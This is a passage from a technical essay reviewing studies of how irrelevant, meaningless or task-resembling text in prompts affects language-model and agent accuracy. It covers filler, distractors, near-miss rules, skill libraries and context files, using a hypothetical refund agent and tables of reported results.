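Even instability can miss opposite effects that cancel out, because the formula averages over the passages before it drops the sign. If half the passages made kettle refunds harder and the other half made them easier by the same amount, $\Delta_i$ would be zero.

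### Subtracting the effect of chance

Both measures are positive even when the added text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs on it will differ by about 12.5 points on average by chance. Chance differences in opposite directions cancel in an ordinary average, but not when averaging their absolute values. Picking out the worst tenth increases the bias because it selects the questions with the unluckiest runs.

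The resampling of plain runs described earlier corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues repeat it 1,000 times, calculate both measures each time, and subtract each measure's average from its observed value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, observed instability was 4.6 points and the chance level was 2.2, leaving 2.4. The same correction reduced worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0.

This correction probably subtracts too much. When a question has a real drop of 60 points, chance makes the measured drop sometimes larger and sometimes smaller but hardly changes its average, so there is little to remove. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half the runs to pick the worst tenth and the other half to measure it. This gave GPT-5.5 a worst-tail degradation of 12.0 points on MMLU-Pro (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 18.4).

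These are the corrected results for the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning and for one of the least steady:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
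| GPQA-Diamond | Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mistral Large 3 | 5.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral Large 3's average on SimpleQA fell by less than two points, but on the worst tenth of questions its chance of answering correctly fell by more than 50 percentage points. Across the models, that chance hardly changed on most questions, and the most improved and most degraded tenths accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The small drops on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of robustness, because when a model gets only 5% of questions right, its accuracy can't fall much further.

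### What the flips look like

One of the printed examples is simple arithmetic, 22 / 2 + 9, with ten answer options. Without filler, GPT-5.4 first named 19, then worked out that the sum is 20 and corrected itself. With filler, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and didn't correct the error. In another example, GPT-5.4 answered correctly only with filler. The question was which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. Without filler it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, and with filler it chose E, the correct answer.

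Zhang and colleagues had another model classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that appeared with filler were calculation mistakes. The changes were not just random variation, since answering a different question from the one asked accounted for 21.1% of the errors that disappeared but only 6.3% of those that appeared.

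Gema and colleagues report a case that suggests one way nonsense could help a model. They disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve that instead. o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, which Gema and colleagues attribute to the puzzle being harder to recognise. Nobody has shown that invented words work in the same way, though this explanation would fit the vowel question.

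### Each model has its own weak questions

The questions that flip differ from model to model, so researchers can't find them once and warn everybody. Zhang and colleagues compared the lists of changes $\Delta_i$ for every pair of models, and the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also listed each model's worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions and, for each pair of models, divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.09, against 0.05 for lists drawn at random.

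Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so the researchers checked how repeatable each model's list is. They split each model's runs into two halves and calculated the changes separately for each half. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. With that level of repeatability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. Each model is therefore weak on certain questions consistently from run to run, but those questions barely help predict which ones another model is weak on.

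Filler can affect even two versions of the same model differently. For Google's Gemma, the changes in the base model and in the version trained to follow instructions correlated at only 0.01. An operator who had found the requests on which filler hurts the refund agent might have to find them again after the next upgrade.

Ambiguous wording doesn't predict which questions filler will affect, but the model's uncertainty does so weakly. When its answers to a question differ between runs without filler, adding filler is more likely to change the success rate (rank correlation 0.21), though the change could be in either direction.

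These results also make it hard to say that models outgrow the problem. GPT-5.5 is much steadier than GPT-5.4, which fits that view, but GPT-5.4 has a larger worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro than the older GPT-4.1, at 26.2 points against 19.7. Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less steady. On MMLU, an older test of the same kind, instruction training raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5% and its worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Part of that increase in degradation is surely because the model had more correct answers to lose. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3.5 9B, whose accuracy rose by barely a point while its instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3.

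### When reasoning helps

A defender might reasonably reply that most of these figures come from models answering without reasoning, which is not how people use them for difficult work. When Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort on MMLU-Pro, instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply, almost to GPT-5.5's level. Raising effort from medium to high did not further improve the worst tail for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation slips, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

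Asking for steps had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning. The table compares a request for a brief explanation with a request to think step by step, in points:

| Benchmark | Instability: brief | Instability: step by step | Worst tail: brief | Worst tail: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
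| SimpleQA Verified | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The gain was smaller on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model can recall facts. Writing out steps can catch an arithmetic error such as 11 + 9 = 19, but it helps less when the model misremembers a fact, such as the standings in a football league.

### When reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of question. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but one to five distractors separate the opening from the question. These are either statements about probabilities or fragments of Python code.

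The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt set a budget and, for most models, told the model to use all of it. In the natural version, the model reasoned with no set budget, and the researchers ranked its five answers to each question by reasoning length. In both versions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on questions with probability distractors fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to between 85% and 90% with a lot. With Python code as the distractor and a large budget, its accuracy fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five probability distractors. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 92% on the probability questions, and its accuracy on the Python questions rose with the budget, though from a lower starting point than Claude's.

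Results from the natural version don't establish that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a confused model will probably write more, and confusion could produce both the length and the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's collapse appeared only in this version. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' report that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer when distractors are present. The controlled results for Claude are harder to dismiss, although telling a model to use thousands of tokens to count two pieces of fruit is itself likely to cause errors. But when Gema and colleagues told the models that they need not use the whole budget, the Claude models still got worse as it grew.

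In their reasoning, models considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. This looks like the over-reading described earlier, continued over more reasoning steps. It may also explain why the two sets of results differ, since extra steps can correct a mistake on a hard question but mainly give the model more chances to use the distractor when there is nothing to work out.

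The models in this study date from 2025: three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three of OpenAI's o-series, two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues have since varied reasoning effort in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but they used invented words rather than misleading sums and tested no Claude model. Their results don't show whether later Claude models still reason their way from the correct answer, two, to a wrong one.

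### Filler that cuts reasoning short

Both of those studies treat the amount of reasoning as something the user sets. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that irrelevant text changes it too. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five models reasoned for less time and solved fewer problems:

| Model | Accuracy: problem alone | Accuracy: after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens: problem alone | Reasoning tokens: after Shakespeare |
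|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Average accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points, and most of these falls are too large to fit the optimistic version of the fourth view. In repeated runs with Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, the losses were mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points with Shakespeare as the filler. With Zhang and colleagues' invented words, the same model lost only 2.1 points on that benchmark at its lowest reasoning effort. The studies differ in both filler and reasoning effort, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but a stable average in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee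 a stable average in another.

The models treated the Shakespeare extract as separate from the problem. If Qwen3-32B mentioned the extract at all, it dismissed it as irrelevant. But it checked its answers less. On a set of easier maths problems, its reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, while its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36.1%.

To test whether the filler itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished pieces of reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem, it did so 46% of the time, and the word "wait", which often introduces a recheck, appeared in 5% of continuations instead of 11%. The reasoning up to the cut was identical in both cases, so the filler must have caused the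 difference.

Prompting the models to recheck their reasoning helped somewhat. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare extract. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% if the extract stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% if they removed it, close to the 72.7% for the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% at best. Telling the models to use maximum effort raised the accuracy of both by three or four points when the prompt included the extract, but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b. It also left the shortening of the reasoning about as large as before.

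Shorter reasoning is probably only part of the explanation, however. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on problems with irrelevant text in front. Its reasoning then stayed almost as long with filler as without, but the extra reasoning did little for its accuracy. After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. After the same amount of unrelated conversation, it fell by 6.3 points, up from 5.4.

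Filler also doesn't seem to shorten every model's reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at high effort, GPT-5.5 used 522 reasoning tokens per question on MMLU-Pro without filler and 516 with it, and GPT-5.4 used slightly more with filler than without. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b used 20% fewer tokens with filler. MMLU-Pro needs far less reasoning than olympiad problems, so the two GPT-5 models may have had little checking to cut.

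### When a stable average is enough

The claim that stronger models ignore irrelevant text is still defensible when the added text is meaningless. Such text hardly changes GPT-5.5's average score, and the model's score on its worst tenth of questions falls by about 10 points, compared with about 50 for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 comes close to the same level with a little reasoning. The claim does not extend to stray instructions, which larger Qwen3 models obeyed more often than small ones, or to very hard problems that need long reasoning.

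The defender can also question whether instability is distraction. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to a prompt's format, with no change in meaning, shifted accuracy by up to 76%. Perhaps any harmless edit flips a few answers, and adding 10,000 tokens of nonsense is a large edit of this kind. Testing this would require rewording each question without adding anything, then comparing the resulting instability with that caused by the nonsense. If the two were equal, trimming prompts would be a less promising cure, because deleting the refund agent's 54 inapplicable rules would also be an edit and would flip some answers.

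Whether this matters depends on what the model is used for. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort 100,000 customer messages by topic, and each wrong label wastes ten seconds of a clerk's time. The shop cares about the total number of wrong labels, which it can work out from the average. The average is also a reasonable way to choose between two models for this job.

When an agent handles refunds, one that goes to the wrong card because of extra text is not made good by another that the extra text happens to correct. Because a model stays weak on the same questions, customers with kettles will keep having trouble while everyone else is fine. An operator therefore has to compare success on each kind of request with and without the extra text, and look at the worst results instead of the mean. At 20 runs each way, 200 kinds of request take 8,000 runs, which have to be repeated for each new model.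 To limit the initial number of runs, the operator can start with requests on which the agent's answers already vary between runs without the extra text.

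## Whether length or resemblance to the task does the harm

Suppose an operator finds that the refund agent does worse with extra text in its prompt and has to decide what to cut. If the harm comes from length, every addition makes the agent worse, and ten pages about volcanoes are as bad as ten pages of shop policy. If it comes from resemblance to the task, the pages about volcanoes are harmless, and the operator should look for near-misses, meaning text that the model could mistake for something it needs. When a customer returns a kettle, the shop's rule on cancelling a pending order is a near-miss, but its rule on wholesale accounts mostly isn't.

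Many experiments cannot tell these explanations apart, because the text they add makes the prompt longer and brings in near-misses at the same time.

### How attention could make length costly

Almost all current language models rely on attention, a mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The model gives every earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

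$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights always add up to one, so each useless token takes a small share from the useful ones. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 points more than each of $N$ irrelevant tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

$$w=\frac{e^5}{e^5+N}$$

| Irrelevant tokens ($N$) | Weight on the relevant token | Score advantage that would keep the weight at 0.60 |
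|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

On this account, any filler does harm, whatever it is about, but real models have several ways to limit that harm. The last column shows that the advantage needs to grow by only 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in filler, and training can teach a model to produce larger advantages. A model also has many attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism with their own scores, spread over dozens of layers. If one head finds the relevant token, it can pass the content on to later layers. Some heads give weight only to nearby tokens, so distant filler does not reduce the weight those tokens receive. The contributions of thousands of unrelated tokens may also partly cancel out, which would reduce the damage done by weight on filler.

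Resemblance also matters in the same formula. A near-miss that scores 4 takes as much weight as about 55 ordinary tokens, since $e^4\approx54.6$. Adding five of them to 100 ordinary tokens lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.60 to 0.28, as would adding about 270 more ordinary tokens. A near-miss also contributes specific wrong information, such as another customer's order number, whereas filler contributes only noise. Length and resemblance could therefore both do harm, and the practical question is how large each effect is.

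### Long prompts in which the model finds everything

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg gave an early demonstration of a length effect in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). They padded short true-or-false reasoning questions with irrelevant text, and accuracy had already fallen at about 3,000 tokens, far below the input limits of the models they tested, which are now outdated.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models do worse on longer prompts even when they can retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. The study was designed to rule out a simple explanation for many failures on long prompts, that the model didn't find the fact it needed. Across five models tested on maths, question answering and coding, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the prompts grew, at lengths well within what the models' makers claim to support. It fell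 by a similar amount when the evidence was placed immediately before the question.

The drop also remained when the researchers replaced the filler with blank space, and even when they masked it so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens. Diluted attention can't explain the drop in the masked case, because a masked token has a weight of exactly zero. But masked filler still changes the position of the remaining tokens in the prompt. If few of the training texts were long, the model had little training on such positions, which may be why it reasons worse there, though the experiment does not prove this.

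The researchers propose having the model recite the relevant evidence before it starts on the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. This can help only if the model can find the evidence.

The wide range of results suggests that the harm per added token varies with the model and the task. The average harm was close to zero when Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of GPT-5.5's questions. Length can also do harm indirectly. Rodionov and colleagues found that a long extract from Shakespeare made models check their answers less.

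*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) is widely quoted as evidence for the length effect. Eliav reports that it tested 18 commercial models on prompts of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found none that retrieved reliably across its full advertised window. Chroma, which published the report, sells software for retrieving relevant passages from large collections, so it benefits commercially if long prompts are thought unreliable, though this is no reason to dismiss the measurements. A model that was perfect up to 100,000 tokens and failed at 500,000 would also count as unreliable across its full window, so an operator can infer little from the finding about a prompt of 5,000 tokens.

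### An encyclopedia of invented places

Eliav's second experiment gives a better idea of where simple recall starts to fail. A program wrote the "Book of Veyra", which describes 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have learnt these facts in training. Eliav cut the book into slices of nominally 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and asked five models questions such as the name of the star in the Flasb system. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash could take the two longest slices.

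Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every text format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to 82–87% in three of the four formats and to 38% in the fourth. Depending on the format, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85–97% at 256,000 tokens and 67–87% at 512,000. Gemini Flash's accuracy never fell below 90%.

Most agents have prompts much shorter than 64,000 tokens, so on this evidence, length alone shouldn't stop a current model from finding a clearly labelled fact in one.

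Eliav also asked questions with a false premise, such as whether the star of Flasb is 500,000 kilometres wide, when the book gives 412,000. The models rarely accepted the false figure. As the text grew, they increasingly declined to answer:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
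| Gemini Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Some of the recall failures were also refusals. With the text in Markdown at 512,000 tokens, three quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers to recall questions were statements that it had insufficient information. Eliav suggests that training that penalises confident mistakes may make models more likely to decline to answer, but did not test this.

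At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled facts almost perfectly, yet it declined to answer 70% of the questions that asked it to check a fact. This resembles the finding of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, since the model could find the information but did not always use it.

The experiment is poor evidence about the effect of length alone, because any harm could come from the length or from the similar entries. As a slice grows from 34 entries to 8,779, it includes more similar entries, and Eliav deliberately let their details overlap, so that many solar systems share a discoverer.

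Claude Haiku also did worst on the shortest text. The four formats contain the same facts but different amounts of markup. At the nominal 128,000 tokens, the plain version has about 94,000 tokens and the table version about 128,000, by a standard count. Claude Haiku scored 38% on the plain version and 87% on the table. The plain version lacks headings to mark where one entry ends and the next begins, and their absence may have mattered more here than the table's 34,000 extra tokens.

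### The same length with closer distractors

A tester can isolate the effect of resemblance by keeping the number of distractors the same and changing only how similar they are to the task. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) did this in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, using three kinds of puzzle and five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one target problem among several others and repeated the target's question at the end.

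The first kind of puzzle is a maths problem. In one, Julia starts with 195 scones, shares five packs of seven, gets 23 back and loses five, which leaves 178. A distant distractor for this problem is about Gavin and his catches in a sport, while a close one is about Julia and her cookies but uses different operations. In the second kind, the model sees a chain of five changes between substances with invented names and has to work out which substance the chain began with. In the third, it sees pairs of words with short codes and has to work out the rule that links the codes, such as putting an exclamation mark in front.

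| Puzzle | Distractors | Accuracy with distant distractors | Accuracy with close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 9 | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Chains of changes | 9 | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Code analogies | 4 | 52.3% | 21.0% |

Differences in length can't explain these results. Gupta and colleagues found that prompt length was no better than chance at distinguishing prompts with close distractors from those with distant ones.

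For the maths problems, this is good evidence that resemblance does harm by itself. Distant distractors also did harm, but it took many of them. Accuracy fell from 89.3% with none to 86.8% with 19 and 75.3% with 49. Nine close distractors therefore lowered accuracy more than 19 distant ones but less than 49.

The drop for the analogies is much larger but harder to interpret, because close distractors may leave the puzzle without a single right answer. A target might pair American states with cities and mark the second code with an exclamation mark. Close distractors use the same type of relation with a different mark, such as a hash sign. The prompt then gives a new pair and asks the model to apply "the SAME transformation", but its printed template doesn't show which examples the new pair belongs with. If the model followed the majority of the examples, it would usually be wrong. The 21%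 accuracy fits this explanation, since random guessing among the three permitted rules would give 33%. With distant distractors, the subject of the pairs shows which rule to use.

The chains show that resemblance can also be harmless. Gupta and colleagues point out that the question names a substance found only in the target chain, so the model can identify that chain however similar the others are. They don't explain why close distractors slightly raised accuracy. The improvement came mainly from two of the weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B.

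Together, these results suggest that a distractor does harm when it could fill the same role as the information the model needs and nothing obvious rules it out, which is a narrower version of the resemblance explanation. Earlier results fit this. In GSM-IC, a sentence about a character's relative did more harm than one about a stranger, and the agents in the Task Alignment Benchmark more often carried out an unneeded request when it seemed related to their job. The Book of Veyra fits too, since each entry has a unique name and recall stayed almost perfect with more than a thousand similar entries in the prompt.

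#### Arrangement matters as well

Gupta and colleagues also rearranged the prompts without adding anything. They mixed the lines of the different problems together but kept each line's label, so a careful reader could still reconstruct the target problem. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1% on the maths problems, by 14.2 points on the chains and by 31.2 points on the analogies.

The loss was more than four times as large as that from close distractors in the maths problems, even though the length and content of the prompt had not changed. A model evidently needs cues that show which pieces of text belong together. When an experiment scatters irrelevant sentences through a problem, some of the effect may therefore come from breaking the problem up.

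#### Signs inside the models

The same study offers some evidence that the number of distractors and their resemblance to the task affect models differently. The researchers took 30 measurements of a model's internal activity while it read a prompt, and trained a small classifier on them to tell harder presentations of a problem from easier ones. They then tested the classifier on a type of difficulty left out of its training, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.99 when the left-out type was a larger number of distractors, but only 0.58 when it was distractors that more closely resembled the task.

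The features of a model's activity that are common to the other difficulties also appear when there are many distractors, but barely when the distractors are close. The result for the number of distractors may be partly mechanical, however, because several of the measurements are averages over all the tokens in the prompt. In many models the first token has unusually strong activity, so adding any text would lower such an average whether or not the prompt was harder for the model.

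### Contracts and research papers

These puzzles are artificial and the models are small, so Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on real documents. This test comes nearest to measuring the effects of length and resemblance side by side, because it varies the number of distractors and how closely they resemble the task.

For the contracts, the model had to extract the clause that answers a legal question, and the distractors were passages from other contracts. For the research papers, it had to answer a question about one paper, and the distractors were other whole papers. The close distractors were those that a standard text-comparison model rated most similar to the target. The score measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. These are averages over the four models:

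| Material | Items in the prompt | Distant or random distractors | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1 | 74.4 | – |
| Contracts | 5 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Contracts | 20 | 58.5 | 47.4 |
| Contracts | 50 | 47.5 | 37.2 |
| Papers | 1 | 45.7 | – |
| Papers | 3 | 37.1 | 33.7 |
| Papers | 5 | 33.1 | 29.8 |
| Papers | 7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |

Length and resemblance to the task both lowered scores, for contracts and for papers. For contracts, 19 similar passages did as much harm as 49 random ones. For papers, the number mattered far more than the resemblance. Going from one paper to seven lowered scores by 22 points, while replacing the six dissimilar papers with similar ones lowered them by only about three more. With seven papers, GPT-5's score fell by 12.7 points, and the scores of the two Qwen models fell by about 30.

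The fall in the third column may reflect resemblance as well as length, because even a random contract passage shares the target's style and perhaps its subject. The gap between the columns may therefore show only part of the effect of resemblance. The passages that contain the answers are about 100 words long, so 50 of similar length would make a prompt of around 5,000 words. GPT-5 lost almost 28 points on that prompt, whereas its successor GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing on average with Zhang and colleagues' even longer run of invented words. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but length alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5's loss.

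Some of the random passages may contain competing answers. For example, if the question is which law governs the agreement, a passage from another contract can give that contract's governing law. Gupta and colleagues excluded close passages that contained the same type of clause as the answer, but they do not mention doing this for the random passages. If they didn't, the table overstates the harm from random passages and understates the extra harm from close ones.

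### Skills that almost fit

Agents face a practical version of this problem when they choose among skills. A skill is a document of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a sales report. An agent loads a skill when it judges that it needs one. Companies accumulate skills, and some differ only in a detail, such as which department they are for.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, gave models a library containing the right skills for a task and 50 wrong ones. The wrong skills were either random, from the same field as the task, or highly similar to the right ones. If $G$ is the set of right skills and $\hat S$ the set the model selects, the score is

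$$F_1=\frac{2\,|\hat S\cap G|}{|\hat S|+|G|}$$

A model that needs one skill and selects it together with a wrong one scores $2/(2+1)\approx0.67$. The average scores were:

| Model | 50 random skills | 50 highly similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Skills from the same field did an intermediate amount of harm. The models date from 2026, so skills that resemble the task but don't fit it still harm the performance of even the strongest systems.

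The number of skills mattered too. In another test, Zhu and colleagues gradually added real skills from a public collection. GPT-5.5's score had fallen by 0.10 once there were about 55 wrong skills, and Claude Opus 4.7's had fallen by the same amount once there were about 195. With 50,000 wrong skills, the models scored 0.33 and 0.46, respectively. Replacing 50 random skills with similar ones lowered GPT-5.5's score more than twice as much as adding the first 55 wrong skills did.

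The models explored the library by listing, searching and reading, so a larger library does not necessarily mean a longer prompt. A larger library also contains more skills that happen to resemble the right one. These can increase how much a model reads, because it has to open two similar documents to tell them apart but can dismiss an unrelated one by its title. The paper does not report how much text the models read in each case.

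The experiment also measures only whether a model chose the right skills, and an agent can choose badly and still finish the job. In a separate test of complete tasks, Zhu and colleagues added two unrelated skills and three similar but inapplicable ones to the right skills. Success fell from 88% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 80% to 76% for GPT-5.5, a difference of only four and two tasks out of 50. Because all five skills were added together, it is impossible to tell which of them caused the drop.

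Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, measured success on complete tasks and tested only wrong skills that were closely matched. They always included the right skill and added zero, two, four or eight wrong ones from the top results of two search programs. Accuracy fell for all the models as the number of wrong skills grew. It fell most when the prompt contained the full text of every skill, and less when the prompt contained only names and descriptions and the model could choose which skills to open.

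Length could explain this difference, since the number of near-misses stayed the same while the amount of text changed. But the full text of a wrong skill also contains a detailed procedure, which the model might have followed by mistake. Su, Long and colleagues blame both an overloaded prompt and confusion between procedures. They did not add unrelated skills of the same length for comparison, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

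### How far the two effects have been separated

Irrelevant material that resembles the task does harm even when length stays the same. The maths problems about Julia establish this for small models, and the test with 50 similar skills makes it very likely for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The harm depends on whether the material plausibly seems usable for the task, so counting shared words would be a poor way to identify harmful material.

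Length alone also does harm, as the results with blank and masked filler show, but the size of this effect in current models is much less certain. It seems small for short questions after 10,000 tokens of nonsense, and larger for problems that need long reasoning. The refund agent's 54 inapplicable rules would total only about 1,600 tokens if each took 30, so their resemblance to the task is more likely to do harm than their length.

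The experiments with contracts, papers and the Book of Veyra don't settle how the effects combine, because none of them includes a long prompt filled with unrelated text. An experiment on the refund agent could include one. The tester would write 20 near-miss rules, such as the one on cancelling a pending order, and make four prompts. Each contains the six applicable rules, and text about volcanoes brings it to the required length:

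| | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **No near-miss rules** | A | B |
| **20 near-miss rules** | C | D |

If the letters stand for the agent's success rates, then

$$\text{cost of length}=A-B\qquad\qquad\text{cost of resemblance}=A-C$$

$$\text{extra cost of having both}=(C-D)-(A-B)$$

The applicable rules have to stay in the same place, and none of the 20 may change the correct action. The tester should also keep each rule in one piece, because mixing lines together did so much harm. The tester would be wise to repeat the experiment with a second kind of filler, since gpt-oss-120b's performance fell far more with Shakespeare than with invented words.

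If A and B are equal and C is lower, the operator can leave harmless text alone and remove or reword the near-misses. If B is lower and C equals A, any cut of the same length would help equally. If the extra harm is well above zero, near-misses do more damage as a prompt gets longer, so a rule that was harmless in a short prompt could start to cause mistakes after the operator added unrelated text. The contract results hint at this, because the gap between random and close passages widened from about 7 points with five passages to about 11 with 20. But the number of close passages also rose with length, and only the comparison of C with D keeps that number the same.

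## Whether rules that do not apply make an agent worse

Leaving 54 inapplicable rules in the refund agent's prompt could make the agent worse in three ways. It might fail at the task, for example by refunding the wrong item. It might issue the right refund but break one of the six applicable rules, perhaps by not getting an explicit "yes". Or it might do everything correctly but also do needless work, such as checking whether the customer has a wholesale account.

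Testers need to measure these problems separately, because checking only whether the money arrived won't reveal the missing "yes", and counting broken rules won't reveal the wasted search.

Any of the three can also happen when the agent follows a rule that does not apply, such as the rule to ask why the customer is cancelling. The customer may only have to answer an extra question, or she may give up before she gets her money. Such a rule might also do harm just by being in the prompt, even if the agent never acts on it.

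### Task success with and without a context file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026, later revised) reports the largest experiment on standing guidance, which compared coding agents with and without a context file.

The study used two sets of Python tasks. The first contained 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established collection of real issues from popular projects, none of which had a context file. The second, CtxBench, contained 138 tasks built for the study from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written a context file. These files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

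Four agents attempted each task once in each of three conditions: with no context file, with a file that a model had generated using the setup command that the agent's maker recommends, and with the developers' own file. The last condition was possible only on CtxBench. An agent solved a task if its code passed all the tests. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Tasks | Context file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
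|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench | Generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CtxBench | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CtxBench | Generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CtxBench | Developers' | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered success by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CtxBench (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The only significant difference was that success was about 4 points higher with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). Claude Code's 8-point drop with generated files is uncertain because each of its CtxBench scores has a standard error of about 4 points.

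A result that is not significant can still hide a real effect. The p-values on CtxBench imply a standard error $s$ of about 2 points for each average difference $d$. Then

$$\text{95\% interval}\approx d\pm1.96\,s\qquad\qquad\text{smallest effect detected 80\% of the time}\approx2.8\,s$$

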